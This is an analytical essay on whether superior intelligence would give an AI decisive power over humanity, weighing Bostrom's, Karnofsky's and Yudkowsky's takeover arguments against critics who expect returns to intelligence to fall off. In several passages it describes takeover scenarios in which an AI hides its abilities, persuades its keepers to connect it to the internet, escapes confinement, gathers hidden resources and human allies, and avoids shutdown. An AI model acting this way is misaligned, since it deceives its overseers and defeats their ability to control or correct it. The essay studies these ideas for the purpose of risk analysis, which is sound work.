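# Limits of intelligence as a source of decisive power

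## What is in dispute: intelligence, its returns, and decisive power

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much control over the world a mind gains by being cleverer than its rivals, and about where further cleverness stops helping. Arguments that AI could overpower humanity usually assume that the gain is large, so that a system much smarter than people would outthink and outmanoeuvre them. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates his case as premises. The first is that a machine better than people at nearly every kind of thinking is likely to arrive within decades or centuries. The next, which one can doubt while accepting the first, is that some such machine would probably acquire a decisive strategic advantage.

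Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one agent achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may have to be safe from every later attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed with it would not have achieved domination. Evidence that intelligence cannot secure domination would therefore not show that a hostile AI is harmless.

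Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that achieve goals, compared between agents with the same information and resources. Holding these fixed makes it possible to ask how much of an agent's success came from thinking and how much from what it already had. Otherwise, an agent could count as more intelligent just because it had an army, and "intelligence brings power" would be true by definition.

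The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formally defined intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute this score, and the agent with the best average may still lose to a specialist on a particular task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the score only to support a looser definition of superintelligence as a system that far exceeds people, and large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. The comparison with groups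 matters for any argument about power because people hold power through armies, firms and governments, and a machine that could outwit any one person might still be unable to outwit an organization.

### Better, faster, more numerous

A machine can surpass people by thinking better thoughts, by thinking the same thoughts faster, or by running many copies of itself at once. Bostrom calls these quality, speed and collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on them, compares them to the ways one baker can outdo another, by making better cakes, making them faster or making more of them.

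These gains are not interchangeable. According to the summary, a person searching the internet for a single fact at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra copies help when a task splits into parts that can run in parallel with little communication. A single fast mind needs neither condition, so in principle it can do whatever a comparable crowd can. One possible exception, according to the summary, is that crowds bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. Quality is harder to reason about, because nobody has a good account of what it would mean to multiply it by ten.

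For software, speed and number look like the easier gains. By Bostrom's figures, digital components run ten million times faster than neurons, although this does not translate directly into the speed of a whole train of thought. A program can also be copied exactly, including its memories, so one trained specialist can become as many as the hardware can run. Genewein and colleagues list this among the advantages that grow with more computing power. They also list a limit on speed. Faster thinking does not shorten experiments that no simulation can replace, or the time it takes to build things. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster loses most of that advantage if its next step depends on a slow experiment.

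### Two kinds of returns

"Returns to intelligence" means how much more an agent achieves in the world for each further gain in intelligence. A similar name is often used for a different quantity, which is how easily research makes AI smarter. Work on "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, is about this second quantity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes two effects that slow such research and that economists include in their models. Doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are found.

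Both drags affect how hard it is to build a smarter machine. What the machine could do once built is a separate question. AI research might become very slow while each small gain in intelligence still brought a great deal of power, or machines might become smarter very quickly but gain little power from it.

Ord lists several limits that an intelligence explosion might hit. Even an optimal reasoner, he writes, would need to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose at unbalanced games, and may face intractable prediction problems in systems that are chaotic or contain other agents. He also warns that progress may stall well below the optimum for lack of training data, better chips or better algorithms. Forecasts of an omniscient or perfectly rational end product may therefore describe a machine that nobody can build.

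He also raises a measurement problem that affects almost every claim in this dispute. Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, and even if they agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would have no agreed way to quantify the difference. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but that scale is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same improvement is exponential. Returns can therefore appear to rise on one reasonable scale and fall on another, so the claim that returns to intelligence diminish has no definite meaning until someone specifies what each axis measures.

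### Headroom

One way to avoid the problem of units is to consider a task's headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why headroom might be small. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, where two competent players always draw. Or it may be so hard that nobody, however intelligent, could do it well. Their main examples of such hard tasks are predictions about chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. They accept that many other tasks leave ample headroom.

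Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on their post that a limit on what any mind can do is weak evidence of how far a machine could surpass people. He asked readers to imagine an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, each running at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. Such an AI would plainly surpass humanity without being omniscient. The example is effective against anyone who argues that humans are safe because the weather is unpredictable. It is weaker as evidence about intelligence, because the robot bodies are resources that an AI would have to get from somewhere.

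Another commenter argued that headroom depends on the goal. People deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by coping with whatever arrives. Greater intelligence could therefore do little to improve forecasts of rain on a given day next month but still do much to help keep the harvest dry. A limit on one means of reaching a goal may leave other means open.

### How large a lead wins

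Headroom describes performance against a task. Power usually involves performance against an opponent, and here economists have a simple and useful formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took it from Gordon Tullock's work on firms and lobbies that spend money to win favours, and applied it to battles, elections, strikes and lawsuits. If two rivals have strengths a and b, then

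P(A wins) = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a difference in strength determines who wins. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls it a crucial determinant of the outcome. At m = 1, the odds of winning equal the ratio of strengths. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 1, however small its lead. The table shows A's chance of winning for three sizes of lead.

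| A's strength relative to B's | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 51% | 52% | 62% |
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 times | 76% | 91% | 99.999% |

Each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of their strengths. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) notes that multiplying both sides' resources by the same factor leaves their chances unchanged. An agent can therefore have diminishing returns in absolute performance and still be nearly certain to beat a rival. Suppose that each doubling of an agent's strength adds one point to the quality of its work, so that agents of strength 1, 2, 4 and 8 score 10, 11, 12 and 13. Each further point takes more added strength than the last, yet at m = 5 each agent beats the one just below it 97% of the time, and the top agent loses to the bottom one about once in 33,000 contests.

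The example compares the agents' underlying strength. If we instead compare the quality of their work, the scores are 11 and 10, the lead shrinks to 10%, and the better agent wins 62% of the time at m = 5. People who agree about how performance improves with intelligence can still disagree about how likely the better agent is to win, because they use different quantities for a and b.

Researchers cannot estimate m from strengths inferred from results, because the usual rating models define strength so that m equals 1. They have to measure a and b independently of who won, and they have done so for programs that learn board games, using computing power as the measure. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that in the game Hex a program needs about twice its opponent's computing power to win two games in three, which puts m close to 1. This holds only until the programs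 have enough computing power to play perfectly, after which adding more does not improve their play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same kind of relation in other games, with playing strength growing as a power of the size of the program's neural network. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a smaller exponent for computing power in Oware, a board game of the mancala family, than in Connect Four and Pentago. These exponents combine the effect of computing power on skill with the effect of skill on winning, so they do not isolate the returns to intelligence, but they do show that the value of a given lead depends on the game.

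The stronger side's chance of winning also depends on the rules. A player who wins 67% of single games wins a best-of-21 match about 94% of the time, so a long struggle with many separate rounds favours the stronger side more than any one round does. But a player who wins 97% of single games has only a 74% chance of winning ten in a row, so a weaker side that needs just one success in several attempts has a much better chance than it would in a single game.

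The larger question is what determines a and b. Hirshleifer notes that one can multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how effectively it uses them, and intelligence fits naturally into that coefficient. Suppose A uses its resources four times as effectively as B, but B has ten times as much. A's strength is then 0.4 of B's, and A wins 29% of the time at m = 1 but only 1% of the time at m = 5. High decisiveness favors the side with the greater total strength, so it helps the cleverer side only if its advantage in intelligence outweighs any disadvantage in resources. This is why Ord's remark about unbalanced games applies even to a perfect player.

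The opponent can also change its effort. In *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991), the poorer contender has reason to put a larger share of its resources into the fight, and often improves its relative position as a result. The richer side pulls further ahead only when decisiveness is high enough. The formula also implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything. Hirshleifer thought this realistic for an open battlefield with full information, but less so where the losers have refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted. In the latter cases he preferred a formula based on the difference between the two sides' efforts, which leaves the weaker side some share even if it does not fight. Complete world domination leaves the weaker side no share, so it requires more than winning most contests.

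Bostrom and others who expect superior intelligence to be decisive think that machines could far exceed humans in the skills that bring power, that a lead in those skills reliably wins, and that a clever enough machine could acquire the resources it lacked at the start. Some critics expect the returns to intelligence to fall off near the human level. They think people already get most of what thinking can deliver, and that further gains depend on data, time and materials. Others argue that human power has always come mainly from tools, institutions and accumulated culture rather than from individual minds, and that a newcomer would have to obtain these before it could use them. Much of the disagreement is factual: how far ahead anyone can predict, how much computation good plans require, whether thought can replace experiment, and how much know-how is unwritten. The rest concerns the values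 of a, b and m in games, wars, markets and attempts at persuasion.

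## The case that superior intelligence would be decisive

Two arguments lead to the conclusion that machine intelligence could overpower humanity. In the better-known one, a machine wins because it thinks far better than its opponents. In the other, machines win because there are so many of them, each thinking about as well as a capable person. Writers often conflate the two arguments, although they rest on different assumptions and would fail under different conditions.

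### Better thinking

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) attributes humans' dominance over other animals mainly to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. These let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology accumulated over generations until people could build hydrogen bombs, computers and factory farms. He finds it plausible that anything much more intelligent than people would be extremely powerful, because it could accumulate knowledge and invent technology faster, and would plan better.

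He sees no reason to think people are near the top of the scale of intelligence. The gap between a genius and an ordinary person looks large only because people mostly compare themselves with one another. He suggests that a superintelligent machine might be as far above an average human as that human is above a beetle or a worm. He does not claim to know what practical advantage such a gap would give. He writes that if somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do.

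Bostrom lists six skills that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economically productive work. An agent has a superpower, in his terms, if its ability in one of these substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold each superpower at a time. An agent that could out-plan everyone else on Earth put together would win contests of planning almost by definition. It is more doubtful that greater intelligence would put a machine this far ahead. Such a lead is more plausible in hacking than in technology research, where the rest of the world has laboratories and factories as well as ideas.

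Bostrom argues that skill at improving AI can produce the other skills. A machine good enough at AI research could redesign itself to acquire whatever it lacked, including social skill. Past what he calls the crossover, the machine contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, so each gain speeds up the next. In one of his models, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of it. He offers the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that improvements keep getting easier as the machine gets smarter.

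Fast growth matters to the argument about power because it turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose that one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, and that a system needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader's system becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival's reaches the crossover. Leads of this length are ordinary. Bostrom puts the gap between the first country and the second at between one and 60 months for six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite.

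None of those leads ended in world domination, even though for about four years only the United States had the atomic bomb. Bostrom points to the almost unthinkable toll of using that lead in a war of conquest. He argues that a machine might lack several of the restraints on governments. It need not value each further gain less than the last, its parts need not plot against one another, and a large enough technological lead would keep the toll of conquest low. These arguments mostly concern whether whoever holds a lead would use it. Bostrom leaves open whether the American monopoly could have given the United States control of the world.

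His takeover scenario describes how a program that starts with no army and no money might gain power. It improves with its programmers' help at first and then mostly by its own work. It then hides its abilities and intentions while it gathers computers, money and human helpers, and it acts openly only when secrecy no longer matters. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the argument, states the premise in terms of both cognitive and physical means of gaining control of the Earth's resources. In Hirshleifer's terms, the machine begins with high effectiveness and few resources, and it has to use its effectiveness to gain resources during the secret phase.

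Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent program on an isolated computer might persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet, or find a flaw in the software that confines it. Once connected, it could earn money and hire people. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview for his publisher, Oxford University Press, he says more bluntly that a real superintelligence's plans "would very likely work". He asks whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against people if every human had an off-switch at the back of the neck.

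### One plan that works

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, are even more confident in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival.

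*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not claim to know the steps by which a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity. Steven Adler explains in his review that the book separates hard predictions about the path from easy ones about the outcome. An ice cube in a cup of water will melt, although nobody can predict the movement of each molecule. The chess program Stockfish will beat you, although you cannot predict its moves.

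This is a good answer to the objection that the argument fails unless its proponents can name the winning move. But people are sure about ice and Stockfish because they have a tested theory of ice and a long record of Stockfish's games. We have no such record of contests between humanity and a machine that outclasses it at everything.

The argument is that a better thinker considers more plans, including some that its opponents have never thought of and so cannot guard against. Only one of these plans has to work, so its opponents have to stop all of them.

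This last asymmetry helps more if the agent can try again after a failure. If a plan has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds 33% of the time. An agent that can try ten such plans, with independent chances, succeeds at least once 98% of the time. But if the first failure alerts people and they shut the agent down, its chance stays at 33%. The asymmetry therefore helps most when the agent's failures go unnoticed, or when it can tell in advance which plan will work.

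A wider search also finds a winning plan only if one exists. Bostrom stipulates that a superintelligence would not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure. This rule is reasonable, but it means that flaws in a particular scenario do not count against the general claim. Evidence about whether people have overlooked many routes to power would bear on that claim. New technologies keep arriving, which suggests that people have, though most of these technologies took many people a long time to make work.

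In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They think this offers people little protection, because nothing places the bottlenecks close to the human range and biological brains have limitations that machines lack. Human intelligence has many limitations too, yet it put people on the moon and left chimpanzees far behind.

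Part of this reply doesn't address what the authors had just conceded, that machines might become much more intelligent than people and still gain little power from it. Only the comparisons with the moon landing and the chimpanzees bear on power, so the strength of the reply depends on those two.

*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* answers the objection that intelligence is too varied to rank. It argues that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is a little silly to insist that they are equal. That is fair as a general comparison, but a plan can still fail for lack of a single skill. Bostrom himself notes that an AI brilliant at engineering might need many other abilities to obtain materials and deal with unexpected malfunctions.

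### Many ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes that AI systems can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, but not that they think better than people. He then asks how many of them there would be.

Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky draws on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. With as much computation as the training took, the developer could then run a single copy for

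10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years,

which is the same as 300 million copies for one year. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The result moves in proportion to its inputs. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be 30 million, still more than ten times the US armed forces.

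The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to fit more copies onto each chip. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, so hardware growth alone could raise the number of AIs the world can run from 270 million one year to about 540 million the next.

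Karnofsky's argument depends on this growth. Suppose strength in Hirshleifer's formula is just the number of workers, and every working-age person is on the human side. The 300 million copies would then have 6% of the human side's strength, and would win about 6% of the time at m = 1 and almost never at m = 5. If they grew to ten times the number of human workers, they would win 91% of the time at m = 1. This calculation understates the machines' strength in some ways, since not everyone would be ready to fight, and Karnofsky expects each copy to have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. Even so, the starting population is far short of overwhelming, and much depends on how people respond while it grows.

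Steven Byrnes imagines an AI with ten trillion fast minds, which would do as much thinking as a quadrillion people. That is about three million times as much as Karnofsky's first 300 million copies would do. With a doubling every year, growth from Karnofsky's level to Byrnes's would take about 22 years.

Genewein and colleagues use a faster rate of tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounding down. After ten years at that rate, the world could run ten billion copies for each one it can run today, which is more than the number of people. They warn that more advanced systems may each need much more computation, which would use up some of the gain.

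Copies of a program would also have advantages that a crowd of people lacks. Besides speed of thought and exact copying, Genewein and colleagues list faster intake and output of information, a larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, and shared learning. When one copy learns something, others can replay its records, and identical copies can also directly share the changes to their internal settings. Replaying records has limits, because observing another's actions is sometimes not enough to learn how to act.

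People could, however, switch off the computers running all these copies. Karnofsky replies that the machines could get human allies to rent servers and buy property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. They could then build up money, weapons and more allies. He calls these scenarios speculative, and they depend on the machines staying hidden or protected until people can no longer easily stop them.

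He also assumes that the AIs act together. One objection is that rival companies and governments would each have AI and so keep one another in check. He answers that what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. His answer holds if the AIs share an aim that people do not. AIs that served rival owners, or had rival aims of their own, would strengthen more than one side.

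### What a ceiling on thinking would change

The table shows what each argument has to assume.

| Assumption | Better thinking | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can think far better than the best groups of people | Yes | No |
| Thinking at that level still brings large gains in power | Yes | No |
| Running a copy costs little compared with training the system | No | Yes |
| The work of very many copies adds up | No | Yes |
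| The machines act together | Only if there are several | Yes |
| They can gain money, hardware and allies before people stop them | Yes | Yes |

If returns to better thinking run out a little above the level of the best human experts, the argument from better thinking loses its distinctive premise, that the machine can devise plans people could not have conceived. The machine also could not count on learning far more than people do from the same evidence, the way the minds in Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" do. The argument from numbers survives, because Karnofsky does not assume that any copy thinks better than a capable person. The larger side would keep its advantage in numbers even if neither side could forecast next month's weather.

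Other limits threaten both arguments. A slow experiment or a shortage of materials can delay a million ordinary minds as surely as one brilliant one. The duplicated work that Ord describes among researchers is a particular problem for Karnofsky's copies, because systems with the same training are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. To defeat the argument from numbers, a critic has to show that such limits are severe or that people would keep control of the hardware, because the argument doesn't require any mind to be much cleverer than Einstein.

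### Humans and chimpanzees

Much of the evidence for the argument from better thinking comes from one comparison, between humans and chimpanzees. Humans are somewhat cleverer, and they decide what happens to chimpanzees. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites Yudkowsky's use of this comparison in 2017 against the AI researcher François Chollet.

Bostrom's own account of human power makes the comparison harder to use. He traces that power to accumulated culture, and his figures on growth show how much of it came late. A few hundred thousand years ago, people needed on the order of a million years to add enough productive capacity to keep another million people alive. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Growth has therefore sped up about a million times since 5000 BC, while human brains, as far as anyone knows, have hardly changed. Intelligence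 may have been necessary for this growth, but a difference in intelligence cannot explain why it sped up when it did.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the comparison in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on superpowers. He points out that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no such gain in power. He suggests that a superintelligent machine might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, but Davis's example counts against assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power.

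In the discussion under the summary, one reader objected that Stone Age people had spread over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. So humans had some large advantage long before writing or cities. But as another reader replied, those people settled new climates with stone tools, clothing and fire, which were already products of culture.

The comparison is between humans, who accumulate knowledge, and chimpanzees, who hardly do. Humanity and a superintelligent machine would both have accumulated knowledge, largely the same at first, because developers train AI on what people have written. We can therefore learn little from chimpanzees about how much extra intelligence is worth when both sides have a culture to draw on. Conquests of large societies by small forces are a closer comparison because both sides had such a culture, but it is hard to separate the effect of intelligence from the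 effects of weapons, disease and allies.

Someone who expects machines to win can reply that machines might develop a cultural advantage of their own over humans. In another comment under the summary, a reader asks why we should credit general intelligence for human success when a better ability to store and pass on information would explain it. If that ability made people powerful, the reader continues, then more bandwidth and better storage and retrieval could be very powerful too. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent machines would eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because people have to compress what they know into words that others must then interpret. On this reading, the comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence for the power of exact copying and shared learning than for the power of brilliance, so it supports the argument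 from numbers more than the argument people usually use it for.

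## The case that the returns to intelligence fall off near the human level

The argument from better thinking holds only if the returns to intelligence stay high well above the human level. Some critics doubt this, although they expect machines to calculate faster than people, remember more and win at chess.

In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith observes that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, while employment and productivity looked much as before. He reports two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions, and a more radical explanation is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. A reader of the blog suggested a third, that physical things take time to build and good models had existed for only about a year. The lack of visible change in the economy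 is consistent with all three explanations, so the case for a ceiling near the human level has to rest on arguments about thinking itself.

### A rounder ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, argued in a series of posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes, that intelligence has a ceiling. He regards it as a conversion ratio with an optimum, and thinks people wrongly picture it as a quantity like height, with no upper limit. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

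ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page about Chollet's tests, gives his 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at unknown tasks. This efficiency is a ratio between skill and experience, and it has a limit. Suppose a learner must find out which of 1,024 equally likely rules governs a device, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Doing this reliably takes at least ten experiments, because n answers distinguish at most 2^n cases, and 2^10 = 1,024. A learner who needs a thousand experiments could become a hundred times as efficient, but one who needs only twelve has little left to gain from more intelligence.

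Chollet's argument therefore depends on how close people are to the optimum, which he doesn't measure in his posts. He says only that smart individuals are not quite there yet. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell's reply to the posts, supports Chollet by citing that people score about 85% on Chollet's ARC test and AI systems score significantly less. Leading AI systems have since passed the human level on the first version of the test. Neither result establishes how close people are to the optimum, because AI systems learn from vastly more data than people do, and a high score after much more experience may still reflect a poor conversion ratio.

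Machines would also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. Chollet answers that people can get most of these from tools. This fits the claim in his 2017 essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that the bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain.

Towell thinks this is the weakest part of the argument. A notebook can hold 500 variables, but its owner can still consider only about seven at once, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. His example is AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists with supercomputers had failed to solve for decades. But AlphaFold is a tool that people built and now use, so while it is good evidence that people with notebooks and older software could be surpassed, it is no evidence that people with AlphaFold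 can be.

He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. That average includes problems with no pattern, so the theorem doesn't imply anything about how well people do on the problems they face. He makes a better, narrower argument that evolution fitted human minds to problems with a handful of interacting parts, such as keeping track of a few companions, and that a mind can be nearly optimal on those problems while doing badly on ones with thousands of parts.

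### Errors that reasoning cannot remove

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think machines can far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation. They argue that speed matters little in most work, and that where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts. They expect many other tasks to have a high irreducible error, which is the error that even the best predictor would make with the information available, and they think people are already close to that limit.

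Let y be the outcome, g a forecaster's prediction, and f the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information. The forecaster's average squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[(y − f)²]

Better reasoning can shrink the first term on the right to zero by bringing g closer to f, but it cannot reduce the last term. Suppose a forecaster's predictions of a party's vote share typically miss by 10 percentage points, for an average squared error of 100, and 90 of that is irreducible. Perfect reasoning would remove only the other 10, reducing the typical miss to about 9.5 points.

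This limit depends on the information available. A forecaster who pays for a better poll changes f and lowers the irreducible part. The argument therefore restricts what thinking can add to given evidence, but a powerful agent may be able to get more evidence. Smith adds that gathering more evidence can fail too, because in a chaotic system even very precise measurements soon stop helping.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not estimate how much of the error in any task is irreducible, and they admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human flaws, such as limited patience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, treats these predictions as already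 falsified or soon to be.

Another reply is that AI will improve itself until such calculations no longer matter, as AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts. This is a fair challenge to the belief that people are near the limit, since nobody has measured how near they are. But self-improvement doesn't remove the limit, because a system that works from the same information still faces the same irreducible error, however many times it has rewritten itself.

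### Noise in a contest

Irreducible error limits how well anyone can predict, but in a contest an agent only has to predict better than its rival, who faces the same noise. The table covers a contest in which two forecasters predict the same series of events, and whoever comes closer wins the round. One reasons perfectly and the other makes avoidable mistakes. The table gives the perfect reasoner's chance of winning for different shares of irreducible error in the other's total error, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and rounds are independent.

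| Irreducible share of the weaker forecaster's squared error | One round | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 55% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 52% | 63% | 84% |

With 90% irreducible error, perfect reasoning helps little in a single round but almost guarantees victory over a thousand rounds. A trader who places thousands of small bets could get rich from an advantage that a general would hardly notice in one battle. In Hirshleifer's terms, noise lowers the decisiveness of each encounter, but it does not limit the value of a small lead across many encounters whose results add up.

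Real rivals can quit, learn or copy what works, so the right-hand column overstates the leader's prospects in most struggles. A takeover that must succeed at the first attempt is closer to a single round, where noise does protect the weaker side. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay barely covers the kind of contest where a decisive lead would matter most.

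### Three-dimensional chess

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least some parts of science, but they expect much less from it in strategy. Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Heavy computation improves weather forecasts days to weeks ahead, but loses its advantage beyond that. Barak and Edelman argue that companies and countries should be similar, because many hard-to-predict agents interact over years.

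In their essay, Barak and Edelman class a task as short-term if people can judge the product on its merits, as they can with a bridge design. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. An AI engineer might therefore far outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive might have only a slight advantage, if any. Barak and Edelman find some support for this in Swedish army tests, on which chief executives scored lower than doctors.

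They also see an obstacle to training AI on long tasks. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward in 37% of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. Developers have since trained language models by trial and error on software tasks with many steps, so this has proved less of an obstacle than it looked in 2022, though those tasks are still short by the essay's standard.

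Unpredictability harms plans fixed in advance more than plans that are revised along the way. Sailors cross oceans without a weather forecast for the whole voyage. An AI that was better than people at earning money and breaking into computers could build up resources through a long series of short tasks, without a ten-year plan.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that scientists have long-term goals too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when it was far from obvious that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Mathematics has no bad luck of the kind that ruins a business plan, so the example suggests that a long time horizon alone does not make intelligence ineffective.

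How much greater intelligence helps with long plans depends on why steps fail. If each step has a 1% chance of failing, an agent can complete a ten-step plan about 90% of the time. If all the failures come from the agent's own mistakes and it learns to make a tenth as many, it can complete about 105 steps with the same chance of success. But if nine failures in ten come from bad luck, even perfect reasoning extends the plan only from ten steps to eleven. Barak and Edelman are right that greater intelligence adds little to long plans if failures in politics and business are mostly bad luck, and their evidence for this is mostly an analogy with weather.

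### People with machines

Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI trying to take over would face people equipped with powerful short-term AI, and would have to beat the two together. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If people can always use whatever AI can do, this is close to true by definition. In practice, the claim depends on whether people can get tools as good as their opponent's, rely on them and check their work.

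In chess, people can use powerful engines but are no longer needed for the strongest play. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the highest human rating ever at 2882 and the best engines above 3600, a gap at which the engine should take about 98% of the points. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, presumably because the person would now add nothing. Someone with a good engine can still hold off a hostile one, but only if the good engine is trying to win for that person.

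Barak and Edelman are more hopeful about checking an AI's work. Verifying an answer is usually easier than finding it, and undergraduates can learn the quantum mechanics that took humanity thousands of years to discover. This helps with proofs and bridge designs, but much less with strategies, which by their own account nobody can assess before trying them. People would have to take an AI's strategic advice on trust or do without it. They would lose little by doing without it if better strategic thinking brings as little as Barak and Edelman believe, but could lose a great deal if that belief is wrong.

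### Universal machines and larger brains

Barak and Edelman doubt that another leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans is possible, though the comparison suggests it might be. Their argument draws on computer science, where a computing system that passes a certain threshold of complexity can run any program, given enough time and memory, and from then on only its total resources limit it. They suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold, and that since the development of language no individual's intelligence has been the bottleneck for human achievement.

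The weakness here is the phrase "given enough time". Two systems that could eventually compute the same things can still be very unequal in a contest with a deadline. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every calculation of a chess engine, but if the engine performs a billion operations to choose a move and the person manages one a second, the person would need about 32 years to choose the same move.

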